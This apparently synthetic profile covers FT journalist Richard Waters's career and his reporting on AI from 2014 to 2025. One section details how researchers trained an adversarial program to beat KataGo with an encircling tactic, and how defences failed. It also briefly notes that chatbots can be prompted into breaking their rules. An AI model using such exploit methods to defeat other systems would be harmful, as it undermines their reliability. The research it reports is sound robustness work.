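# Richard Waters of the Financial Times: his career and his coverage of artificial intelligence

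## From accountancy reporter in London to West Coast editor

Richard Waters is a British-educated business journalist who worked for the Financial Times (FT) in London and New York before running its San Francisco bureau from 2002 to 2024. The FT is a daily newspaper, first published in London in 1888, that concentrates on business and economics. The Japanese media company Nikkei has owned it since 2015, and by 2019 it had a million paying subscriptions, three-quarters of them digital. As the paper's senior journalist in San Francisco, Waters had the title of West Coast editor. When the FT and MIT Technology Review published Waters and Rotman's *The State of AI* (2025), a debate about artificial intelligence and jobs, they introduced him as "FT columnist and former West Coast editor".

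### Reports, interviews and columns

Waters has written news reports, interviews and columns, which differ in how much they reveal of his opinions.

In a news report, the journalist sets out what happened and attributes contestable claims to others. Waters's 2016 piece about the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee is typical. The blog Afflictor, which reprinted passages from many of Waters's articles under his name, carried part of it. McAfee was taking over a tiny listed investment company, and Waters quoted his ambition to create "a successful and major force in the space". He then recalled that McAfee had gone on the run in Belize after the murder of a neighbour, that Guatemala had deported him to the United States at his own request, and that the police never arrested or charged him over the killing. Waters does not predict in the passage whether the venture will succeed. He does call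 McAfee "controversial" and his behaviour "erratic", and readers may well draw a conclusion from seeing the manhunt described straight after the business plan. In a news report, the writer's views come through mainly in adjectives and the order of the facts, and it is easy to read too much into either.

In Waters's interviews, the quotations are the interviewee's words and are not evidence that Waters agrees. Waters wrote the sentences between them, but many of these summarise the interviewee's opinion, so they may not express his own views either.

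In a column, the writer argues a case under his own name. In a 2014 column, for example, Waters called the output of deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data to find patterns) "parlour tricks, albeit impressive ones". Because this was his own judgement and not a remark by someone he was interviewing, it is evidence of what he thought at the time. Headlines are poor evidence of a writer's views in any of these forms, since on most newspapers an editor writes them.

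### London, and the collapse of BCCI

Before joining the FT, Waters was a reporter and editor on several financial magazines, according to *Richard Waters*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum. He had also spent two years at Lloyds Bank International, lived in Chile and worked as a teacher. His degree is from St Edmund Hall, Oxford. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, an economics research foundation, carries nearly the same text, so the two biographies amount to one source. The text is also old and would omit any prize he has won since it was written. Its latest award dates from 2004, and it lists CNNfn, a financial channel that closed at the end of that year, among the broadcasters on which he appears.

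At the FT in London, he covered audit firms, the rules for reporting company profits, and tax as accountancy and taxation correspondent. As securities industry correspondent, he wrote about firms that deal in shares and bonds. As editor of international capital markets, he oversaw news about how companies and governments raise money from investors across borders. The biography seems to list these jobs in reverse order, which would make the accountancy post the earliest. He was Accountancy Journalist of the Year in 1988.

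His next prize came from a story that involved a great deal of accountancy, that of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The Pakistani financier Agha Hasan Abedi founded the private bank in 1972, and within about ten years it had more than 400 branches in 78 countries. Regulators shut it on 5 July 1991. Paul Foot wrote in *Dirty Money*, a London Review of Books essay, that a million people around the world lost by the closure. The bank had assets of about $20bn on paper that day, according to *big bills still to be paid*, an article in the Middle East business magazine MEED, which added that the balance sheet was "more a work of fiction than fact". Creditors eventually claimed about $9bn, some seven times the fraudulent trading with which Nick Leeson brought down Barings, the London merchant bank, a few years later. Robert Morgenthau, the New York district attorney who indicted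 Abedi, called it the "largest bank fraud in world financial history", a description that the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal* repeats.

Until 1987, neither of BCCI's two auditors, Price Waterhouse and Ernst & Whinney, could examine the whole bank, because BCCI had divided its business between them. Price Waterhouse then took on the audit of the entire group. Managers hid losses from the auditors by leaving deposits off the books, inventing loans and sending money in circles through affiliated companies. Price Waterhouse maintained that BCCI had deceived it until 1990, and that even a well-planned audit can miss a fraud when top managers collude with outsiders to forge the evidence. But Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, argued that most of the invented loans in the Cayman Islands were so obviously fictitious that years of audits should have caught them.

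The accountancy profession later found against the firm on the narrower question of the signatures. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* reported that the Joint Disciplinary Scheme, a watchdog for accountants, had fined Price Waterhouse £150,000 and charged it £825,000 in costs. The firm's Cayman office had given a clean opinion on BCCI's accounts for 1987, 1988 and 1989, although the accounts did not properly disclose the bank's relationship with another Cayman group.

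The affair also reflected badly on the Bank of England. Price Waterhouse warned it early in 1990 that the shortfall in BCCI's accounts threatened BCCI's survival. BCCI stayed open for more than a year after that while the auditors, the Bank of England and the government of Abu Dhabi tried to reorganise it, and customers who knew nothing of the losses kept depositing money. According to the International Compliance Association's summary, an official inquiry under Lord Bingham concluded in 1992 that the Bank of England had failed to spot widespread fraud because of mistakes, not conspiracy or deliberate negligence. Besides the money lost, the case raised doubts about whether depositors could rely on an auditor's signature or a regulator's licence.

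Waters shared the title of Business & Finance Reporter of the Year at the 1992 British Press Awards as one of a team that covered the scandal. The prize is good evidence of the kind of story he worked on, but weak evidence that any particular disclosure was his, because the biography does not specify who on the team wrote what.

### New York

He then spent nine years in New York before moving to San Francisco in 2002, so he must have arrived in about 1993. He worked as Wall Street reporter and New York bureau chief, and became the FT's first information industries editor, responsible for its worldwide coverage of technology, telecommunications and media.

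In that last job he went from writing mostly about finance and accountancy to writing about companies that invested in networks and software. Putting coverage of phone companies, internet firms and media groups under one editor made some sense, because they were then moving into one another's businesses. In 2000, for example, the internet provider AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN and a Hollywood studio. Waters's nine years in New York covered the whole dotcom boom and most of the crash, but the biography gives no dates for his individual posts there, so it is hard to say how much of the boom he covered from the Wall Street side and how much from the technology side. In 2003, a year after he left New York, the British Press Awards shortlisted him again as Business & Finance Reporter of the Year, this time individually.

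### San Francisco and the Google flotation

Waters had been San Francisco bureau chief since 2002, according to *FT expands its San Francisco operation* (Roush, 2024), a report for the trade news site Talking Biz News. The duties Roush lists for Waters's successor show how broad the job had become. They cover Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Tesla, the chip industry, and younger fields such as robotics and quantum computing. By then, other reporters in the bureau covered Apple, Amazon and venture capital.

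In August 2004, two years after Waters arrived in California, Google sold shares to the public for the first time. It was the state's biggest technology story at the time and also a story about capital markets. His coverage won him the Corporate Finance Reporter of the Year award.

Google's flotation was unusual because it sold the shares by auction. In an ordinary flotation, the Taipei Times (2004) explained, the investment banks sound out fund managers, set a price range based on their answers, and invite only company insiders and clients on the banks' own lists to buy before trading begins. If the banks set the price low, those clients gain when the shares rise on the first day. In Google's auction, anyone with an account at a participating bank could bid for a number of shares at a price they chose, and the company and its banks then looked for the highest price at which they could sell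 every share on offer. Suppose a company has 100 shares to sell and receives bids for 40 at $120, 40 at $100 and 50 at $85. At $100 it has buyers for only 80 shares, but at $85 it has buyers for 130, so the price is $85.

In principle this lets small investors in and leaves more of the proceeds with the company. Google would accept bids for as few as five shares, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. But many investors stayed away. The Los Angeles Times' *Stock's 1st-Day Pop Fuels Debate Over IPO Auction* (2004) described a relative shortage of bids and apparent low-balling by some bidders, and Google settled for $85 a share after hoping for between $108 and $135. It raised $1.67bn, having once considered as much as $3.6bn. The shares closed their first day at $100.34, the Associated Press reported in *Not gaga over Google* (2004).

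At $85 each, $1.67bn is about 19.6 million shares, so the $15.34 rise gave buyers a paper gain of about $300m in a day. If the auction had found the market's price, that money would have gone to the sellers. Preventing a first-day jump was much of the reason for using an auction, and this one failed to do it. The argument that week was over whether the fault lay with auctions in general or with the investors who boycotted this one.

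The other issue was control. The public received Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders held Class B shares with ten. Class B holders could therefore outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of all the shares, about 9 per cent, leaving public investors very little power to reverse their decisions. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, defended their approach in a letter to investors: "Google is not a conventional company. We do not intend to become one" (quoted in *Google files for quirky IPO*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons). They argued that pressure to meet quarterly expectations too often makes companies give up long-term opportunities.

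Euromoney's *Much ado about Google* counted 267 articles in the FT alone that mentioned Google's flotation over a year, against 125 for Deutsche Postbank's, which was larger. Waters almost certainly wrote only a fraction of these. His prize stands out a little more because so many reporters were covering the story.

### Bill Gates and Peter Thiel

The San Francisco bureau chief also meets current and former leaders of the industry. On 1 November 2013, FT Magazine published an interview with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who by then co-chaired a large charitable foundation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, credited the interview to Waters in its daily news summary.

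At the time of the interview, younger technology companies were campaigning to bring the internet to poor countries. That August Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called connecting the world "one of the greatest challenges of our generation". "Hmm, which is more important, connectivity or malaria vaccine?" Gates asked Waters, and made clear that he would choose the vaccine. He credited innovation with improving the human condition, but said that new technology reaches the people most in need far too slowly, and that a family without a toilet or running water has more urgent needs than a computer. In Malaria.com's *Bill Gates* (2013), which reprinted the start of the interview, he puts child survival and child nutrition first.

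KFF summarised two of the replies to the piece. Paul Szoldra of Business Insider took it as a thinly veiled criticism of Google and Zuckerberg. Tim Worstall disagreed with Gates in Forbes, arguing that the world's main problem is poverty and that connectivity would do more good than anything else, including malaria vaccines, because it helps people create wealth. The question between them is whether connectivity can make very poor people richer soon enough to help a child who may die of malaria this year. Worstall's argument is about the long run, and Gates could have accepted much of it without changing his priorities.

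Waters fairly observed that Gates "often sounds at odds with the new generation of billionaire technocrats". A few lines later he wrote that Gates "is under no illusions" that the internet will do much for the world's poorest. That reports Gates's view, but people generally use the phrase when they agree that the belief in question is mistaken, so it may suggest that Waters slightly favoured Gates's position. A few words are too little evidence for a stronger conclusion.

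Waters kept a greater distance from Peter Thiel, the libertarian technology investor. His profile of Thiel appeared after the Gates interview and, to judge by the order of Afflictor's excerpts, no later than 2014. Thiel argued that the world had lost its technological ambition and entered an "age of diminished expectations". He said biotechnology, aviation and new materials had made little progress because governments regulated the "world of atoms". Computing, the "world of bits", had advanced rapidly for 40 years, he said, because governments had left it alone.

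Software would probably have developed faster than drugs or aircraft under any rules, because it is far cheaper to try out, copy and correct, so the contrast does not establish that regulation caused the difference. Afflictor's blogger objected instead that some regulation might have been useful on Wall Street in the decade of the financial crisis.

In the passage that the blog reprinted, Waters described Thiel rather than addressing his argument. He noted that Thiel's "ums" multiplied when he had to talk about himself. Thiel's opposition to prevailing political ideas struck Waters as "more visceral than intellectual", and he wrote that Thiel "predictably", given his politics, blamed the slowdown in innovation on regulation. These judgements are sharper than anything in the Gates excerpt, but they concern how Thiel came by his opinions. They do not show whether Waters thought innovation had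 slowed, or what he would have blamed if it had.

Gates and Thiel both doubted that the computer industry was delivering the progress it advertised. Gates thought the benefits weren't reaching the poor, and Thiel thought they were confined to computers. A blogger picked these excerpts for his own purposes, so they are weak evidence that Waters preferred to interview dissenters. The same blog also features his interview with Larry Page, who was very hopeful about technology. Waters ran the bureau until March 2024, when the FT gave the job to Stephen Morris, its banking editor, and made Waters its technology writer-at-large.

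## How AI became a main subject, 2014 to 2023

In 2014 artificial intelligence was one of many subjects Waters covered. The articles that Afflictor excerpted under his name cover AI alongside billionaires, antivirus software and a conference on connecting everyday objects to the internet. At the conference Mickey McManus, a researcher at the design software company Autodesk, told Waters that AI would combine with connected objects and 3D printing to transform manufacturing. McManus hinted that three students in a dorm room could then start a car company. In other articles, Waters was starting to examine AI on its own.

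### Parlour tricks

In his 2014 "parlour tricks" column, Waters tried to assess the significance of deep learning's first successes. He explained that the idea was decades old but had become useful only with the computing power of cloud data centres. As evidence, he cited two pattern-recognition systems, one from Google that picked out cats in YouTube videos and Facebook's DeepFace, which recognised faces with 97.35 per cent accuracy.

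Waters described DeepFace as identifying 4,000 people in a collection of 4m images, but Facebook used those images to train the system. The score came from a separate test of whether two photographs showed the same person. That is much easier than picking one person out of 4,000, though humans do only slightly better at it than DeepFace.

He expected the same techniques to help machines interpret language and anticipate what people want, but he objected to treating their output as equivalent to the products of human intelligence. He wrote that readers would need to "know where to apply their skills – and how far to trust them".

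The phrase was fair to the systems of 2014, since DeepFace could only compare faces, but it does not fit what deep learning can do now. By late 2026, models built with it were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Even if these models do not think as people do, that does not make a correct proof any less correct. The advice about trust has lasted better, because a system can be very good at a task on average and still fail badly on particular cases.

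### Larry Page on jobs

Later in 2014 Waters interviewed Larry Page, by then Google's chief executive, about what such technology would do to work. Page expected computers and robots to become good at most jobs. He thought nine people in ten would give up their present work if they could, and saw no sense in keeping people in jobs that machines could do more efficiently. He said new technology would make businesses ten times more efficient, and that the resulting fall in prices would make up for the disruption. He also said the median house in Palo Alto, which then cost more than $1m, could cost $50,000, though mainly because of freeing land for building.

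The argument depends on companies passing their savings on to customers and on people still having some income. If prices fall to a tenth of what they were, someone whose income halves can still buy five times as much as before, which is the case Page's answer covers. It leaves out people with no income, who could still buy nothing.

US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since the interview, and houses in Palo Alto have become far more expensive. Page set no date, so this does not refute him, but he did expect cheaper goods to cushion the disruption "in the short term". Waters distanced himself somewhat from Page's opinions, calling him a "perennial optimist" about technology and observing that the pace of change had begun to frighten people, but he did not say whether he thought Page was wrong.

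### Start-ups, assistants and Watson

Around the start of 2015, Waters reported on investors' rush into AI start-ups and saw a risk that many of the companies would not find anything profitable to do. The entrepreneurs he quoted openly acknowledged the risk. Tim Tuttle, whose company Expect Labs had just raised $13m, compared AI platforms to Swiss army knives because they could do many things, but nobody knew which of those things customers would pay well for. Stephen Purpura of Context Relevant doubted that machine learning was a valuable business on its own and predicted that larger companies would buy many of the start-ups.

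He was right about both firms. Cisco bought Tuttle's in 2017 and the security company eSentire bought Purpura's in 2018, after both had changed their names. His wider judgement looks weaker now. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has revenue of about $50bn a year from general-purpose AI, and the versatility that worried Tuttle is much of what its customers pay for. But OpenAI was still losing money in 2025, when Waters examined its spending in his columns.

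Microsoft designed its virtual assistant, Cortana, to ask permission before reading a user's email for flight details, because the company thought people did not want their phones to surprise them. In an article about virtual assistants, Waters said he expected such restraint to disappear as companies competed. He thought a handful of "all-knowing assistants" might dominate, as Google had in search, and that by choosing on their users' behalf they would have the power to determine whether other businesses succeeded or failed.

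Microsoft shut down the Cortana app in 2023, and a few companies' chatbots now get most of the traffic, so Waters was broadly right about the concentration. He did not foresee that the winners would include OpenAI, which did not exist when he wrote.

In early 2016, Waters compared IBM's claims about Watson with its results. Watson had become famous in 2011 by beating the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then announced projects to "end cancer" and speed up Africa's development, along with a wide-ranging partnership with Citibank that, Waters reported, quickly came to nothing. From 2014, the company sold smaller services under the Watson name, such as software that judged the mood of a batch of tweets or scored a person's writing on 52 characteristics.

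Waters thought this modest approach was starting to produce results. His best example was Woodside, an Australian energy company, which had fed Watson more than 20,000 documents from 30 years of projects. Its engineers could look up, for instance, how their predecessors had calculated the maximum pressure for a pipeline. That is useful, but close to what a good search engine does, and critics made much the same complaint. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought IBM was putting the Watson name on things that were not Watson. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, saw no evidence that IBM could repeat its quiz-show success in broader settings.

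IBM's sale of much of its Watson health business to a private equity firm in 2022 supported the critics' view. Waters had given their criticism plenty of space in his coverage, but he judged the new strategy more favourably than they did.

### Two warnings in 2018

Waters argued that AI was "in danger of being overrated" in *Why we are in danger of overestimating AI* (2018), an article under his byline in MHI Spectra, the online magazine of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. He noted that machines could read medical images as well as a radiologist, and that speech recognition and translation had improved greatly. He based his criticism on how people trained the technology. In supervised learning, they show a network many labelled examples, such as pictures of cats marked "cat", and adjust the connections between its artificial neurons until its answers match the labels. Andrew Ng, a founder of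 Google's deep learning project, told him that this method suits problems where a clear input leads to a clear output.

Other experts thought the limits were more fundamental. David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project at IBM, called deep learning a statistical technique that found patterns and made predictions without real understanding. Etzioni said no deep learning program had the common sense of a small child. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned that hype could bring another "AI winter", a collapse in enthusiasm and funding like that of the 1970s, especially if self-driving cars or another of the field's main hopes fell short.

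Self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers had promised, but there was no AI winter, and investment grew enormously. Etzioni had wanted AI that could handle many tasks without a huge data set for each. Large language models now do this, although their makers first train them on vast amounts of general text.

Waters's choice of experts partly explains why the article was too gloomy. Marcus was a persistent critic of deep learning, and Ferrucci and Etzioni both wanted more attention for other approaches. Waters quoted only one prominent deep learning researcher, Ng, and quoted him on the technology's limits. Yet near the end Waters named two developments that might overcome some of the problems, and large language models rely on both: learning from unlabelled data, and transferring what a system has learned to a new task.

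His second warning that year was about deception. In May 2018 Google demonstrated an assistant that could telephone a business and converse in a voice that could pass for human. Waters asked in an FT column whether a voice that could trick people into conversation was "destined to become the political robocall from hell". The campaigner Leggett named a blog post after the column, *Google’s AI fest offers an ominous glimpse of the robot future*, and also quoted the social media theorist Zeynep Tufekci in it, who called the demonstration "horrifying". Google responded on 11 May that the assistant would routinely identify itself as a robot. Leggett wanted regulators to require that of all robots, since one company's promise does not bind others.

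In January 2024, less than six years after Waters posed his rhetorical question, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month US regulators ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. The calls played a recording, so they were cruder than the conversational machine Waters had in mind, but he had identified the political use of synthetic voices well before most voters had heard one.

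### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Waters also covered Anthropic early, in May 2021, when few people outside the industry had heard of it. Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that a group of former OpenAI researchers had raised $124m for the new company. Its leader, Dario Amodei, had been in charge of AI safety at OpenAI. Anthropic planned to build large models, use human feedback in training them, and make it easier for people to see why a model produced a given answer.

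The report traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1bn in it in 2019. When the deal was announced, Kahn (2019) recalled in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that OpenAI had begun as a non-profit meant to develop AI without needing a financial return. Microsoft's investment increased the tension between research and commerce at OpenAI.

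In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialisation, and said the disagreement was about how to commercialise. This is consistent with a report of disagreements over direction, but it makes the investment look less like the cause. However, founders have reasons to describe a split in a way that suits their present company, and Anthropic has itself taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. The company is now one of the leading AI developers, which makes the 2021 article more important than a report on a $124m funding round would normally be.

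### The flaw in the Go programs

In February 2023 Waters (2023) reported that Kellin Pelrine, an American player one level below the top amateur rank in the board game Go, had beaten the program KataGo in 14 of 15 games. The best Go programs had seemed unbeatable by humans since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Pelrine played without direct help from a computer, using a tactic he had learned from one.

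In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group of their opponent's stones by surrounding it. Pelrine slowly built a large loop around one of KataGo's groups while making moves elsewhere to distract it. KataGo failed to respond even when the loop was nearly complete. Pelrine said a human would spot the danger quite easily.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how the researchers found the weakness. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could also run KataGo's network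 on any position to help predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started with early, weak versions and moved up to stronger ones.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still change the result, and trained a second attacker. This one learned the encircling tactic, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training the second attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

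This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, a setting far stronger than any human. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour a move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring. The attacker plays poor Go that happens to work against KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

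Pelrine studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same by hand. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Waters described the tactic accurately and made clear that a computer had suggested it. He had less support for writing, in his own voice, that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, shared the weakness. Wang and colleagues had tested only Go programs and acknowledged that these might be unusually vulnerable. Chatbots do have a comparable problem, because people keep finding prompts that make them break their rules, but the Go experiments could not show this.

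The article also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Waters did not mention that Russell and Pelrine had both co-written the research paper, so a reader could easily have taken Russell for an independent expert. The paper also made a narrower claim than his, that KataGo is superhuman on average but can still fail catastrophically against an opponent that looks for its weak points.

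### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers had begun work on a defence in December 2022, two months before the article appeared. They started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the encircling attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. But after further training the attacker won 47 per cent of its games, using a slightly different form of the same tactic.

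*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested this defence more thoroughly and also tested two others. KataGo's developers had kept adding positions to its training, including some from the newest attacks, but another attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo looked ahead 65,536 steps per move. The researchers also found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version. It would give away two stones for no benefit, and the rules against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing.

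For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. This made attacks harder without making the program safe. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 steps. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 steps and only 4 per cent at 4,096.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players, but an attacker beat it with the same kind of ring in 78 per cent of games. The researchers concluded that the convolutional design was not the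 cause and suspected that the weakness came from a program learning only from games against itself.

Adam Gleave, whose research company FAR AI designed the attacker, had told Waters that the programs had probably seen too few games of this kind. These results complicate that account. More examples protected KataGo against the attacks in its training, but it failed again when the ring changed shape, whereas novice players can learn the general idea from a short explanation.

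The strongest human players still cannot match KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start and extra time. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the win as a first. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explained that Shin had these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He apparently won without the encircling trick, which Pelrine, a much weaker player, had used to beat KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

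## Columns and analysis since 2024

Waters became technology writer-at-large in March 2024 and was to explore big trends in the industry through analyses and columns. He had already written columns for years, but he no longer had to run the bureau and its daily news coverage as well.

By then the FT had several other people reporting on AI. Roush listed it among the fields that Morris, the new bureau chief, would cover. Cristina Criddle, the new technology correspondent in San Francisco, was to focus on West Coast AI start-ups as part of a global team led from London by Madhumita Murgia, the FT's AI editor. So Waters could choose his subjects more freely. In March 2025, for example, he wrote about quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. But he returned to AI in three pieces between September and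 December 2025, in which he considered whether it would earn enough to justify what companies were spending on it.

### OpenAI's trillion-dollar plan

In September 2025 OpenAI announced a series of huge deals for data centres and chips. In the Financial Times' *OpenAI is upping the ante massively*, Waters described the announcements as "a calculated display of self-confidence", meant to persuade customers, employees and partners that OpenAI was still ahead in the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. He thought the company needed to look confident because its lead in language models was shrinking and it was in the middle of a messy corporate restructuring.

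This is a judgement about motive, and Waters cited no insider or document to support it. OpenAI also had a practical reason to sign such deals, because it was short of computing power and data centres take years to build. That explains why it ordered so much, but not why it announced so much so early, which Waters's interpretation explains more convincingly. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

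Waters estimated that the agreements would cover about $1tn of spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. One agreement, with the chipmaker Nvidia, could support more than $500bn of data centres. Another $400bn might go on five sites that Oracle and SoftBank were to build for Stargate, a project OpenAI had announced at the White House in January.

Adding two other large sums in the column to this $1tn total would count some of the same buildings and chips twice. Nvidia's promised investment of up to $100bn would help pay for the $500bn of data centres. The $300bn that OpenAI was due to pay Oracle by 2030 was for cloud computing from data centres that Oracle had to build first.

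Waters called his figure a back-of-the-envelope tally and questioned how much of the capacity would be built. The five Stargate sites had a three-year timetable, but the Nvidia deal had no end date.

### Nvidia's $100bn

Under the Nvidia plan, OpenAI would install 10 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia would buy OpenAI shares in stages as the data centres opened. Nvidia would invest the first $10bn after the first data centre opened, which Waters did not expect before the second half of 2026.

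Analysts thought the plan would bring Nvidia $350bn to $400bn in chip sales for its $100bn investment. Critics called such deals circular because the supplier was helping a customer pay for the supplier's own products. But even the full $100bn would have covered no more than a fifth of the cost. OpenAI and its partners would still have had to find at least $400bn, so whoever provided that money would have taken the larger risk.

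The deal never closed. A $30bn investment replaced it, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans's newsletter of 22 February 2026 (Evans, 2026). The $10bn payment that Waters had described was therefore dropped along with the original plan, before the first data centre was due to open.

His doubts about the deal were justified, and if anything he treated it as more settled than it was. He wrote that Nvidia had "at least secured an important commitment" from OpenAI to remain a customer, and in November he described a tenth of the planned capacity as a firm commitment. The companies had signed only a letter of intent, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, confirmed that December that they still had no definitive agreement.

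Waters also considered the $100bn critical to OpenAI's attempt to outspend much richer rivals. OpenAI managed without most of it, partly because Amazon and SoftBank agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars in early 2026. It also reduced its spending plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments worth about $1.4tn over eight years. By February, Evans wrote, the company planned to spend $600bn by 2030. If the spending were spread evenly, it would fall from about $175bn a year to about $120bn, though the periods differ and OpenAI could still spend heavily after 2030.

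### Oracle and the question of who pays

Waters was more worried about Oracle. It was taking on most of the Stargate construction although it was, in his words, "a relative minnow" in the data-centre business and already had significant debt. He asked who would be liable for the data centres if demand was lower than expected, and where the cash to support so much borrowing would come from.

The size of the contract explains his concern. OpenAI had promised Oracle $300bn over five years, or $60bn a year, which is more than four times its 2025 revenue of about $13bn. Oracle would still have to repay its own lenders if OpenAI could not pay.

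Oracle's shares had nevertheless soared when investors learned of the contract, while Nvidia's gain after its own deal quickly disappeared. Waters found the difference hard to justify because the Oracle contract left so many questions open. Investors soon came to agree with him, and by late November 2025 Oracle's shares had lost all of that gain. In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise $45bn to $50bn that year by selling debt and shares. So part of the answer to Waters's question is that Oracle's lenders and shareholders carry much of the risk.

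In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, which would have left taxpayers sharing the risk. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

### The revenue test

Waters wrote at the end of the Financial Times column that most of the Stargate capacity would not be available until later in the decade. Before then, he argued, OpenAI had to show that demand for computing still exceeded supply and that customers would pay "serious money" for its services. In his view, only large and sustained revenue growth could support the plan.

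OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot so far. Altman expected annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) to be more than $20bn at the end of 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs in detail about AI, quoted an FT report from that summer that put it at over $40bn, up 35 per cent in the quarter to date. It had therefore been about $30bn when the quarter began, and had doubled in well under a year.

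That is an impressive result, but $40bn is still less than the average annual bill from Oracle, before OpenAI pays its staff or other suppliers. OpenAI needs several more years of rapid growth, and one good year is not enough to tell whether growth will last.

OpenAI also lost its lead in sales. According to the same report, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65bn in July, up from $47bn in May. The two companies may count sales made through cloud providers differently, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, customers have shown that they will pay a lot for AI, but not that most of the money will go to OpenAI. Waters had noticed OpenAI's shrinking technical lead, but he mentioned it as a reason for the announcements and did not explore how it might affect the company's ability to pay for them.

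Others have since made that connection. In an opinion article for Fortune, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) described OpenAI as "caught in a down-round trap". In a down round, a company sells new shares at a lower price than in its previous fundraising, which reduces the value of earlier investors' holdings and can make the next investors more cautious. A company that commits to spending far more than it earns depends on investors' confidence as well as on its customers, so OpenAI could pass Waters's revenue test and still struggle to finance its plans.

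### Was it a bubble?

Waters was less alarmed by the spending than his September column might suggest. In mid-November 2025 he wrote a column about talk of an AI bubble, in which he considered data centres, chips and the technology itself. *AI bubble trouble talk is overblown*, a summary by the Indian investment firm Marcellus, quotes the column at length.

Waters pointed out that most of the data-centre boom had not happened yet. Much of OpenAI's $1.4tn was "notional", because the later stages would go ahead only if demand held up and other investors could be found. He thought AI companies' shortage of capacity was hardly a sign of imminent disaster. Demand for chips was still rising, and Nvidia's rival AMD had just predicted a market worth $1tn a year by 2030. He acknowledged that chip shares usually rise and fall sharply with the business cycle and that a cut in data-centre spending would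 hurt them badly, but he saw no such cut coming soon.

The point about notional spending is a good answer to the fear that companies had already wasted $1.4tn, but a weaker one to the fear of a stock-market bubble. Investors can bid up shares because of data centres that nobody has built yet, as they had just done with Oracle.

A shortage is not conclusive evidence either. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months. Traffic was growing much more slowly, and after the crash most of the fibre lay unused. Waters could fairly reply that AI companies were using new chips as soon as they got them, so the demand already existed. But OpenAI was losing money, so its customers were not paying the full cost of what they used, and some of the demand might disappear if they had to.

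Waters came close to this in his third argument. He wrote that the real danger was that the flaws of large language models, such as making things up, would limit their usefulness, or that high running costs would make them "chronically uneconomic for many purposes". He thought it would take some time to find out. Marcellus concluded that nobody could call AI a bubble until the returns were known. That conclusion is too strong, because investors can judge that a price assumes implausibly high returns without knowing the actual ones, and a warning is of little use once the returns are known.

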